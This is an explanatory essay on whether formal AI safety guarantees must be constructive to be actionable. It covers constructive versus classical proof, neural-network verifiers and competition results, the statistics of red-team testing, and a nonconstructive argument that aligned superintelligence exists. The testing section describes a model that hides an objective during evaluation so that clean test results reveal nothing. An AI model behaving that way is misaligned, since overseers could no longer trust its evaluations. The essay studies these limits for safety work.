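# Whether formal safety guarantees for AI systems must be constructive to be actionable

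## What a formal guarantee says, what a constructive proof is, and what it means to act on one

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem that a mathematical model of an AI system, or of a class of possible AI systems, satisfies a stated specification under stated assumptions. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The idea comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science in which engineers prove properties of programs and circuits instead of only testing them. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use formal verification. The method is attractive because a proof can cover every input, even when there are infinitely many, while a test checks only the inputs that someone thought to try.

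Some safety theorems concern a system that has already been built. Others state that a safe system exists, but their proofs may not identify it. Mathematicians have argued for more than a century about whether to accept existence proofs of this second kind. Those who object want proofs to be constructive, meaning that a proof that an object exists must also give a way to find it. In AI safety, the dispute is about whether a guarantee must be constructive before a developer, a regulator or an AI agent can act on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate quantitative safety guarantees for their systems.

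### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee consists of a model of the system, a specification, a set of assumptions, and a proof that the model meets the specification under those assumptions. Wing writes the claim to be proved as E, M ⊨ P, which reads "in the environment E, the system M satisfies the property P", where E includes the assumptions. In one of her examples, M is a program whose parts run at the same time and use locks to avoid interfering with each other. P is freedom from deadlock, which occurs when the parts are all waiting for one another. A proof of P shows that M will never deadlock if the assumptions in E hold.

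This invented example is small enough to show the whole theorem. A controller fills a 10-litre tank. At each step it reads the level, in whole litres, and opens the inlet if the level is 8 or lower; otherwise it keeps the inlet shut. That rule is the system model. The specification is that the level never passes 10 litres. The assumptions are that the sensor reads correctly, the tank starts at 10 litres or less, an open inlet adds at most 2 litres per step, and a shut inlet adds nothing.

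The proof has two cases. If the level is 8 or lower, the next level is at most 8 + 2 = 10. If the level is 9 or 10, the inlet stays shut and the level cannot rise. A permitted level is therefore always followed by a permitted level, and since the tank starts at a permitted level, it never overflows. The theorem depends on its assumptions, though. If the inlet can add 3 litres per step, a tank at 8 can go to 11.

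seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor), has a guarantee of the same shape on a much larger scale. Its developers have proved that the C code of every verified configuration behaves exactly as their specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware must work correctly, about 340 lines of hand-written ARM assembly code must be right, and some 1,200 lines of start-up code must have put the kernel into a proper initial state. Engineers have to check these things by other means, because the proof concerns the model and leaves open how closely the running machine matches it.

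The assumptions are harder to write down for AI systems. Programmers prove ordinary software correct against a fixed and known model of the machine, but a robot operates in surroundings that its designer knows only in part. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats this as perhaps the most important difference between the two kinds of verification. Machine learning adds another difficulty, because people train a model to work on data outside its training set. Wing therefore adds the data to the formula, D, M ⊨ P, and asks which distributions of data the property should cover. Requiring it to hold for "all possible distributions of data" is too much, since developers intend a model only for the distributions that the real world produces. Someone then has to describe that class of distributions correctly.

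A formal guarantee can also be quantitative. The formal definition from Dalrymple and colleagues has four parts: a policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions), a world model (a mathematical description of the agent's environment), a specification that assigns the policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and a verifier that computes or estimates that number. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. Both a bound on the probability of an accident and a proof that the accident cannot happen in the model fit this definition.

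*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes how engineers usually obtain such a theorem. They give a verification program a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and the program returns yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a particular run of the system that breaks the property. With some tools, a "yes" comes with a certificate, an explicit object such as a proof file that a simple program can check.

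The tank theorem is a universal claim that, in every run of one particular controller, the level stays at or below 10. By contrast, "some controller keeps this tank from overflowing" is an existence claim. It is true if there is a witness, meaning a particular controller that keeps the tank from overflowing. The rule above is a witness. A valve that never opens is also a witness, which shows that an existence claim is only as useful as the specification it contains.

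In symbols, with c for a controller and r for a run, the claim about the controller in hand is

∀r Safe(c, r),

and the existence claim is

∃c ∀r Safe(c, r).

The two correspond to different engineering jobs. In verification, engineers start with a given system. In automatic synthesis, as *Sciduction* (2012) describes it, they start with a specification and a model of the environment and try to produce a system. An existence theorem with no witness proves that such a system exists but doesn't produce it. People have argued this way about aligned superintelligence, claiming that it is possible in principle but offering no design.

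### Constructive and classical proof

It is possible to prove that something exists without finding it. The usual example is a proof that there are irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. Irrational numbers are numbers that can't be written as a fraction of two whole numbers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives a short classical proof, which turns on the number √2^√2. This number is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, take a = √2 and b = √2, and the claim holds. If it is irrational, take a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then

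a^b = (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 · √2) = √2^2 = 2,

which is rational, so the claim holds again. One of the two pairs must work.

Someone who has followed every step still cannot name the pair. The proof applies the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false, to "√2^√2 is rational" without determining whether that statement is true. A classical proof is one that may use this law, so it can show that something exists without providing a witness.

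The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* offers a pair outright: a = √2 and b = log2(9), the exponent that turns 2 into 9. The calculation is

√2^log2(9) = (2^(1/2))^log2(9) = (2^log2(9))^(1/2) = 9^(1/2) = 3.

It remains to check that log2(9) is irrational. Suppose it equalled p/q for positive whole numbers p and q. Then 2^p would equal 9^q, and an even number would equal an odd one. This is a constructive proof, one that yields a witness, or a method for finding a witness, for every existence claim it makes. (√2^√2 is in fact irrational, so the second pair in the classical proof is the one that works. Showing that takes a separate argument.)

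The dispute over nonconstructive proofs goes back to 1890, when David Hilbert proved that certain finite sets of algebraic expressions must exist, without producing them. Paul Gordan, a specialist in the field, replied that this was theology and not mathematics. Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl later wrote that pure existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location".

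L. E. J. Brouwer went further than complaint and rebuilt mathematics on constructive lines. The reading of logic that constructive mathematicians now use carries his name together with those of his pupil Arend Heyting and of Andrey Kolmogorov. It fixes what a person must have in hand before asserting something:

- To prove "P or Q", one must have a proof of P or a proof of Q.
- To prove "there exists an x with property P", one must construct a particular x and prove that it has the property.

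On this reading, the law of excluded middle cannot be assumed in general. Asserting "P or not P" for every P would mean claiming a proof or a refutation of every statement, and mathematicians have neither for some statements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes.

A constructive proof of "for every x there is a suitable y" is a method that takes any x and returns a y, along with evidence that this y is suitable. Such a method is a program, so one can read the proof as a program and, in principle, run it. For the tank, a constructive proof that every permitted level has a safe inlet setting would contain a controller.

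Constructive mathematics allows some proofs by contradiction, contrary to a common belief, and this matters for safety claims. The argument about log2(9) assumed that the number was a fraction and derived a contradiction. That argument is constructive, because proving that something is *not* so means showing that assuming it leads to a contradiction. Constructive mathematicians reject the step from "it is contradictory that no such object exists" to "here is such an object". An engineer can therefore prove constructively that no run of a given controller reaches a forbidden state by assuming that some run does and deriving a contradiction. But if the engineer assumes that no safe controller exists and derives a contradiction, the result is a classical existence theorem that doesn't provide a controller.

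The irrational-number trick also works for safety. Suppose a team has two candidate controllers and has proved that the first is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true and that the second is safe if it is false. By excluded middle, at least one of them is safe. The team has proved that a safe controller exists and has the code for both candidates, but still cannot tell which one to install. The theorem is still useful because it narrows the search to two candidates and a single open question.

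### What it means to act on a guarantee

Whether a theorem like that is useful depends on what the team has to decide. A guarantee is actionable for a particular decision if learning it should change which available option the decision-maker chooses, given their own probabilities and what is at stake. The same theorem can therefore be actionable for one person but not for another.

Four decisions come up repeatedly with AI systems. Developers and regulators decide whether to deploy a particular system, developers decide how to build a safe one, funders decide whether to pay for a search for one, and laboratories decide whether to stop a line of work that could be hopeless. The proof about the tank controller bears directly on whether to deploy it. A proof that some safe controller exists, without identifying one, does not bear directly on that decision, but it may well bear on the funder's.

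An illustrative calculation shows how. Suppose a search for a safe design costs 10 and a success pays 100, in whatever units one likes. If a safe design exists, the search has a 0.2 chance of finding it, and if none exists the search must fail. Write p for the funder's probability that a safe design exists. The expected value of paying for the search is

p × 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 20p − 10.

A sceptical funder starts at p = 0.05, so the search is worth 1 − 10 = −9 and the funder should keep the money. Then somebody publishes a classical proof that a safe design exists, without providing a witness. If the funder accepts the proof, p rises to 1, the search is worth 20 − 10 = +10, and the funder should pay for it. By the definition above, the proof is actionable for the funding decision, although there is still nothing to deploy.

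Whether the proof is actionable depends on the funder's initial value of p. The search breaks even at p = 0.5. A funder who started at p = 0.6 already valued the search at +2 and would have paid for it anyway. The proof raises that value to +10 but doesn't change the decision, so it is not actionable for this funder.

The calculation also depends on the 0.2 chance of finding a design if one exists, which the existence proof does not change. If that chance were only 0.05, the search would be worth 5 − 10 = −5 even to a funder who was certain that a design existed. So with these figures, the existence proof can change the decision only if the chance of finding a design is at least 0.1. The theorem must also cover the same designs that the search can reach. If the proof allows designs too large for anybody to build or recognise, p can go to 1 while the chance of finding one falls close to zero.

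A constructive proof would be worth much more to the same funder if its witness were a design that engineers could use. The funder would not have to pay for a search with a 0.8 chance of finding nothing. Ignoring the cost of building the system, the funder would gain the full 100, compared with an expected 10 from paying for the search.

### The strong thesis and its rival

The strong thesis is that one can act only on constructive guarantees. It is appealing because people run, license and install particular systems, and an existence theorem without a witness doesn't supply one. Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians also write and check proofs, builds in this distinction. Its users may appeal to a choice principle that yields an object from the statement that one exists, but *Axioms and Computation* explains that they must mark any definition that draws data from the principle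 as "noncomputable". Imperial College London's *the axiom of choice* explains that the word means the object exists but nobody has an algorithm for it. On the strong thesis, a safety guarantee without a witness should be labeled the same way.

The main rival view is that whether a guarantee must be constructive to be actionable depends on the claim and the decision. Lean also supplies evidence for this view. Its users can write an ordinary program and reason about it with excluded middle, and the program still compiles and runs as long as no classical principle has to produce the data. Spiegel (2025), in *minFac is computable but depends on choice*, was puzzled that the function minFac, which returns the smallest prime factor of a number, runs even though Lean lists the choice principle among the axioms behind it. Kevin Buzzard, replying in the same thread, suggested that the classical principle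 enters only in a proof that the function has some property, which does no harm. If the same holds for AI systems, a classical proof that a given controller is safe serves the person deploying it as well as a constructive one would. Supporters of this view can also cite the funding example, in which money was moved on the basis of a proof with no witness.

A defender of the strong thesis can reply that the funder acted on a forecast about research, and that no system became safer to run on the day the proof appeared. The defender can add that the function minFac was available to inspect before anyone asked about its properties, so the classical proof never had to supply a witness.

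## Proofs about a system already in hand

A proof about an existing controller or neural network, like one about Lean's minFac function, has no witness to supply. To show that no input leads to a forbidden output, a developer who holds the code or the weights needs only to prove a universal claim, and a classical proof is enough. For a large class of claims, logicians have proved the stronger result that any of them provable in arithmetic with excluded middle is also provable without it.

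### Why excluded middle adds nothing to a universal claim

Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers and uses classical logic. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms about numbers but uses constructive logic. Georg Kreisel proved in the 1950s that if Peano arithmetic proves a statement of the form

∀x ∃y A(x, y),

then Heyting arithmetic proves it too, provided that A is decidable. Decidable means here that for any particular x and y, a calculation of predictable length settles whether A(x, y) is true. Harvey Friedman published a much shorter proof in 1978.

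Many safety claims fit this form. A computer stores its inputs and states as strings of bits, which we can read as whole numbers, and a program calculates with those numbers. "After n steps the tank holds at most 10 litres" is decidable for any particular n, so "the tank never overflows" has the form ∀n A(n), with no y. "From every starting state x there is a step y by which the controller has shut the reactor down" uses the full form.

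The proof starts from the negative translation, which Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen found independently in 1933. It puts "not not" in front of every "or" and every "there exists" in a statement. Excluded middle, "P or not P", becomes "not not (P or not P)", which is weaker and has a constructive proof. If "P or not P" were false, P could not hold, because P would make "P or not P" true. But then "not P" would hold, which would also make "P or not P" true, a contradiction. The other rules of classical logic also remain constructively valid after translation. The translation therefore turns any proof in Peano arithmetic, line by line, into a proof of the translated statement in Heyting arithmetic.

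If A(x) is decidable, it amounts to an equation f(x) = 0, which contains no "or" and no "there exists". The translation therefore leaves the universal claim ∀x A(x) unchanged, so the translated proof is a constructive proof of the original claim.

A claim that contains ∃y needs one more idea, because the translation yields only "for every x, it is contradictory that no suitable y exists". Friedman's trick closes the gap. Fix x and write F for the statement ∃y A(x, y). In constructive logic "not P" is short for "P implies ⊥", where ⊥ is an absurdity such as 0 = 1, so the translated proof ends with

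(F → ⊥) → ⊥.

Friedman replaced ⊥ by F throughout the proof, and every equation E by "E or F". Each step stays valid, even a step that derives an arbitrary statement from ⊥, because F implies all the altered equations. After simplification, the last line reads

(F → F) → F.

Since F → F is trivially true, F follows, and F is the statement that a suitable y exists.

There is also an informal reason to expect the theorem. Because A is decidable, one can search for y by trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until A(x, y) is true, and the classical proof guarantees that the search ends.

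The theorem does not extend to statements of the form "there is a system that is safe for all inputs", or ∃c ∀r Safe(c, r). Trial and error fails for these statements because no finite calculation of this kind can confirm that a candidate c is safe for every r. One example is a monitor that stops runaway programs by halting them after a time limit. For every program e, there is a limit of c steps that never cuts off a run that would have finished. In the classical proof, if e finishes, the number of steps it takes is a suitable limit, and if e never finishes, any limit will do.

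A constructive proof would contain a method for computing c from e. With it, anyone could run e for c steps and learn whether it ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every e. So the statement is provable in Peano arithmetic but not in Heyting arithmetic. The two candidate controllers whose safety depended on Goldbach's conjecture are another example of the ∃∀ form. But once a team has chosen a particular c, only ∀r Safe(c, r) remains to be proved, and the theorem applies again.

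Engineers often work in systems richer than arithmetic that include the axiom of choice. For standard set theory, Gödel's 1938 work implies that this axiom yields no new theorems about whole numbers. Checkers of Lean proofs routinely allow it. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud service for Lean that has handled more than 500 million requests. Its strict proof checker accepts three axioms from Lean's standard library, including choice. It rejects proofs with gaps marked "sorry", proofs that use other axioms, and proofs of a weaker theorem than the one requested. The paper reports that these faults are common in AI-written proofs.

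### A network small enough to verify by hand

Researchers usually describe neural networks with real numbers, and a theorem about whole numbers does not apply to those directly. A small invented network shows that the conclusion can survive anyway. It uses ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, so that ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The network has two inputs between 0 and 1, two ReLU units and one output:

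y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1).

The claim is that y ≤ 1 for every permitted input.

The simplest approach passes ranges through the network. Since x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This interval bound, y ≤ 2, is correct but too weak to prove the claim. For y to equal 2, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it computes each unit's range separately and ignores how the units depend on each other.

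The proof has two cases. If x1 ≥ x2, the second unit outputs 0 and the first outputs x1 − x2, so y = x1 − x2, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If x1 < x2, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs x2 − x1, so y = x2 − x1, which is again at most 1.

Over the reals, splitting the proof into the cases x1 < x2 and x1 ≥ x2 uses excluded middle. In constructive mathematics, a real number is given by a method for approximating it to any accuracy. Two such numbers may agree to a million decimal places, and no general method determines whether they are equal or differ further on. A rearranged proof avoids deciding between the cases. Suppose y > 1. If x1 < x2, then y = x2 − x1 ≤ 1, a contradiction. So x1 < x2 is false, which for constructive reals means that x1 ≥ x2. But then y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1, another contradiction. So y > 1 is false, which is what y ≤ 1 means. The same rearrangement works whenever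 the conclusion is a negation, such as "no input produces a forbidden output".

Straight lines give a proof without any cases. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2, which meets it at both ends of the range. Therefore

y ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2 + (x2 − x1 + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel, because the lines keep track of how each unit depends on x1 and x2.

The split refutes the false claim that y ≤ 0.9, which the bounds y ≤ 2 and y ≤ 1 neither prove nor refute. Where x1 ≥ x2, the output is x1 − x2, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the corner (1, 0). A verifier that works this way returns (1, 0) as a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once. The counterexample is a witness for the existence claim "some input violates the specification", so this kind of refutation is constructive.

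### How verifiers work and what they return

A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. A sound but incomplete verifier for neural networks typically computes bounds like the ones above and reports "unknown" if they are too weak. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately minimal entrant of this type, SuperSimple. It first searches for a counterexample by repeatedly adjusting an input to bring the output closer to a violation. If it finds none, it computes straight-line bounds and reports the property as verified only if the bounds prove it.

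A complete verifier also splits the problem into cases, in a procedure called branch and bound. A ReLU unit passes a positive input through unchanged and outputs 0 for a negative one, so it is linear once the sign of its input is fixed. The verifier picks a unit whose input could still have either sign under the current bounds, treats the two signs as separate cases and computes tighter bounds in each. If the bounds prove the claim in a case, the verifier closes that case. Otherwise, it splits the case again. When a case fixes the sign of every unit's input, the network is linear in that case, and linear programming (a standard method for optimising under linear constraints) finds the largest output exactly.

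For a ReLU network the procedure must end, because the network has finitely many units to split on. But the number of cases can double with each split, and 300 units allow 2^300 sign patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. The method is practical only when good bounds settle most cases early. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites a proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A verifier that was sound, complete and fast on every such network would therefore also solve a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, Rice's theorem rules out a sound and complete verifier, even a slow one.

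Katz and colleagues' verifier, Reluplex, extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It gives each ReLU unit one variable for its input and one for its output, and first solves the linear constraints without enforcing the rule "output = max(input, 0)". Then it repairs the pairs that break the rule. If the repairs keep failing for a unit, it treats the unit's positive and negative inputs as separate cases. Marabou is Reluplex's successor. Alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, instead uses graphics processors to compute straight-line bounds, tightens them by adjusting their slopes, and adds branch and bound. Agarwal lists it among incomplete tools, which is accurate for its bounds alone but not for the version with branch and bound.

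A verifier in the competition can answer that the property holds, that it fails, or that the question is open. If it answers that the property fails, it has to give a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on that input to check it. They have no such check for the answer "holds". They usually don't know the correct answer either, so if two tools disagree, the tool that reports a failure wins only if its counterexample is valid.

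Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 94 answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, as incorrect or missing a counterexample, and one from alpha-beta-CROWN. Vibecheck, the second-placed tool, isn't on that list, but developers still have reason to check its "holds" answers before acting on them, because its creators built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool that wrote most of the code.

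Some researchers have therefore built verifiers that also produce a certificate. For the two-unit network, it could list the cases x1 ≥ x2 and x1 < x2 and show for each one that a violation is impossible. In the first case, a violation of y ≤ 1 would require all of the following:

- x1 ≤ 1
- −x2 ≤ 0
- x2 − x1 < −1

Adding the three inequalities gives 0 < 0, a contradiction. In general, such a certificate records the tree of splits and, for each final case, how many times to count each inequality in the sum. A short program can check the additions without repeating the search. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require such proofs from all entrants. The reason for requiring them is distrust of the verifier's code, so the requirement would be just as reasonable if every mathematician accepted the law of excluded middle.

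### What verifiers can handle

The best-known early results are from 2017, when Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions. Each network has 300 ReLU units, takes five inputs that describe the position, heading and speed of two aircraft, and scores five advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. One property they checked is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

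An instance is one network with one property and one time limit. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances, each with a limit of 116 seconds. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Across the whole regular track, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. SuperSimple, which doesn't use branch and bound, proved 544.

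The overall share makes the state of the art look better than it is, because almost a third of the instances concern classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, so the table shows how alpha-beta-CROWN did on five of them, using figures from Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
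| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Generated road images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The road-image networks are the largest in the table, yet the tool settled all but one instance. They have only five inputs, and each property restricts them to small ranges. The classifiers are smaller but take thousands of pixel values, and the tool left more of their instances unsettled. For CORA, most of the settled instances are refutations, so a high share of settled instances does not mean those networks are safe.

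The properties are also narrow. For an image classifier, the usual one is local robustness, which means that the label of one particular image stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most a small amount. A proof of this does not cover other images. The competition's cersyve benchmark does require properties to hold over the entire range of states of a control system. Three tools settled all 12 of its instances, but the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

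Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, but this lowers its accuracy. One such network classifies 83.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Given up to 1,000 seconds per image, the verification tool alpha-beta-CROWN could certify 66.0% as both correct and robust when each pixel value may change by up to 2/255 of its range. When researchers trained the same architecture for changes of up to 8/255, it classified 57.2% correctly, and the tool could certify 35.5%.

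Frontier language models are far beyond this scale. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. DeepSeek-V3, an openly released language model from 2024, has 671 billion, almost 5,000 times as many. One of the competition's benchmarks, ViT, consists of two image classifiers that are transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each has at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers kept them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify.

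safeNLP comes closer to language than any other benchmark in the competition. It deals with chatbots that should disclose that they are not human and with harmful medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small classifier labels the list. The verifier checks only the classifier. To specify "sentences with the same meaning", the designers generated variants of a sentence and drew the smallest box around their lists of numbers. A proof covers every point in the box, but not a paraphrase that falls outside it or any mistake the language model makes in converting a sentence.

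The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 16 benchmarks in the regular track, and the 2026 edition has 24. But faster verifiers would not by themselves make a language model verifiable, because "the answer gives no dangerous advice" has no accepted formal definition, unlike "the label does not change", which is easy to write as inequalities on a network's outputs.

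### What testing can and cannot prove

Developers of large models therefore rely mostly on tests. A prompt that draws a harmful answer from a model is a witness for "some input violates the specification", and so disproves the claim that every input satisfies it. Passing tests can prove that claim only if they cover every input. Even the ACAS Xu networks, which take just five 32-bit numbers, have 2^160 possible inputs, or about 10^48.

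SobolBox, another competition entrant, runs the network on sampled inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. On the 21 instances about generated road images, the organisers marked two of its answers as incorrect.

Agarwal argues that finitely many tests can't establish whether a system is aligned. In his example, a classifier outputs 1 if a number x between 0 and 1 is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only for x between those two values, so tests outside that gap give the same results for both, even though only the first is aligned. Agarwal applies the conclusion to every fast verifier, but the argument assumes that a verifier learns about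 the system only by running it. A verifier with access to the parameters can read off θ, and interval bounds can cover infinitely many inputs in one calculation.

A clean run, meaning one with no harmful answers, can still support a claim about how often a model fails. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, independently on each prompt, the chance of no harmful answers in n prompts is (1 − p)^n. With n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, that chance falls to 5% at p = 0.0057. A clean run of 520 prompts therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the harm rate, or about one prompt in 174, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still pass 59% of the time.

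Kaur also finds that, in comparing two possible harm rates, p and half of p, a clean run can be stronger evidence than a run with one failure. This is consistent with the logic above, because one failure still refutes the claim that a model never gives a harmful answer, whatever the rate. At p = 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. A run with exactly one failure shifts them by about 7 in the same direction, since about five failures would be expected at the higher rate. When p is below roughly 0.13%, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run.

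Evidence about rates can be actionable. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds between those two hypotheses and considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, the regulator should approve the model only if the tests shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of at least 100. That takes 915 clean prompts if p is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for common harms but far too few for rare ones.

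More skilled testing can reduce these numbers. If a team's full attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds towards "acceptable" by a factor of 9, because the chance of failure is 0.1 for an unsafe model and 0.9 for an acceptable one. But the two success rates are hard to estimate, and if they are equal, a failed campaign provides no evidence either way.

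The calculations for prompt sets also assume that the prompts are independent. Designers often write many variants of the same template, and a model tends to treat them alike. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Without some argument that the prompts resemble what users will send, finding no failures on a benchmark puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment.

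For some properties, more tests of the same kind don't help. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) consider a model that conceals an objective during evaluation. Its test results are the same as those of a model without one, so a clean result doesn't make a hidden objective any less likely. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural tests as enough to show that a capability is present or to bound bias. To show that a hidden objective is absent, they also want evidence from inside the model, such as results from linear probes (simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations). They concede that such methods are not yet mature enough to show this alone.

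A proof over all inputs would cover the concealed behaviour too, because a model can recognise a test only from its input or from the state built up from earlier inputs. To get that proof, someone would have to specify the forbidden behaviour in terms of inputs and outputs, and a verifier would have to handle a model thousands of times larger than any in the competition.

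## Proofs that a safe AI system exists

Nobody can yet prove such a universal claim about a frontier language model. We can still ask whether any AI that powerful could be safe, and some people think none could. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, wrote in 2021 that nobody had published even a rigorous argument that people could control a general AI in principle. Roko, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, tried to supply a proof in 2024. *A Nonconstructive Existence Proof of Aligned Superintelligence* defines an aligned superintelligence as an AI far more capable than people that brings about the outcomes they want, and argues that one exists at least as a mathematical object, without giving a design for it.

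### The lookup-table argument

Roko compares an AI with a team of human advisers. Both receive information about the world and send out instructions, which people or machines then carry out. The argument runs as follows:

1. Consider the outcomes that a team of people could bring about by giving instructions. Each has a description of limited length, namely the list of instructions that leads to it. Roko caps that length, in bits, at the number of neurons in all the human brains on Earth, so there are only finitely many such outcomes.
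2. Given an order of preference, a finite set of outcomes has a best member.
3. The team that would bring about the best outcome responds to a finite range of possible inputs with a finite range of instructions. Its behaviour is therefore a finite function.
4. A lookup table, which lists every possible input with the right output beside it, can compute any finite function. A Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) can implement the table.
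5. Connected to the same sensors and the same machinery as the team, the table gives the same instructions and so brings about the same outcome.

For example, suppose an adviser watches a boiler with two warning lights, one for pressure and one for temperature. There are four possible inputs, so a table with four rows covers the adviser's whole behaviour: with no light, carry on; with the pressure light, open the valve; with the temperature light, cut the fuel; with both, shut down. A machine that looks up the right row behaves as the adviser would, although it contains no knowledge of boilers. Roko applies the same reasoning to teams of up to 10 billion people advising on the whole world.

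If the argument works, anyone who believes that people could reach a good future through their own decisions must also accept that some AI could reach the same one.

### Objections and replies

Other LessWrong users doubted that a table like this is a superintelligence. The commenter drocta pointed out that Roko had shown something about one computational process and then drawn a conclusion about superintelligences, without showing that the process is one. The commenter parodied the argument as imagining that some method has achieved the best possible outcome, calling that method "a superintelligence", and announcing that a superintelligence can achieve the best possible outcome. Roko replied that any process that achieves the best outcome for you deserves the name, and asked what else anyone could require. For drocta, a superintelligence must also be more intelligent than any human in some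 reasonable sense.

The table arguably meets that condition, because it matches a very large team rather than one person. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reports, from a preliminary look at the evidence, that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence at cognitive tasks. But drocta is right about the logic. People who call aligned superintelligence impossible usually mean a system that also surpasses all of humanity working together, and the proof doesn't establish whether such a system could be safe.

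Anon User objected that a real computer gives off heat, which changes the world it is advising on, and takes time, so a correct instruction may arrive too late. Roko answered that the theorem concerns a mathematical object, which has no such limits, and that a compact approximation of the table would think faster than a team of people and emit less heat. Anon User argued that the amount of heat doesn't matter. If the computer affects the world at all, the right output depends on a world that contains the computer producing it, and the proof never solves that circular problem. This objection defeats the claim that the table brings about *exactly* the same outcome. It is weaker against the claim that an AI could do about as well, since human advisers give off heat too.

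Another commenter, mishka, thought the argument too static, because people want certain things, such as a low risk of catastrophe, to stay true indefinitely, and a superintelligence could rewrite itself. Roko said the same argument works for processes. This is true for any fixed period, because each row of the table can hold the full history of inputs instead of only the latest one, which makes the table enormous but still finite. Over an unlimited period, the histories have no maximum length, so the argument from finiteness no longer applies.

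mishka also described a possible world in which catastrophe is unlikely only if no superintelligence exists. Experiments in quantum gravity might destroy everything nearby, for instance, and only a superintelligence might be able to carry them out. Roko replied that if people can stay safe by holding back, an AI can hold back as well, and an AI that beats people at everything must also beat them at refraining. In the end mishka accepted a weaker conclusion by a shorter route. A very capable system can choose not to act, so a superintelligence that doesn't make things notably worse is plausible, and the formal proof adds little to that. The weaker conclusion has the same defect as the valve that never opens, because a system can satisfy it by doing nothing useful.

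The second step of the proof needs an order of preference, and xpym doubted that people have a coherent one. If they prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, none of the three is best. Roko replied that alignment means turning a given order of preference into actions, so the lack of an order is a separate problem. xpym thought that problem had to be solved before the word "alignment" could mean anything. Roko countered that alignment can be hard even when the goal is clear, such as getting an AI to put two strawberries on a plate, identical down to the cells, and do nothing else. Without a coherent order of preference, the proof can't conclude anything about "the best outcome", but the objection doesn't affect the claim that for any particular outcome a team could achieve, some table would achieve it too.

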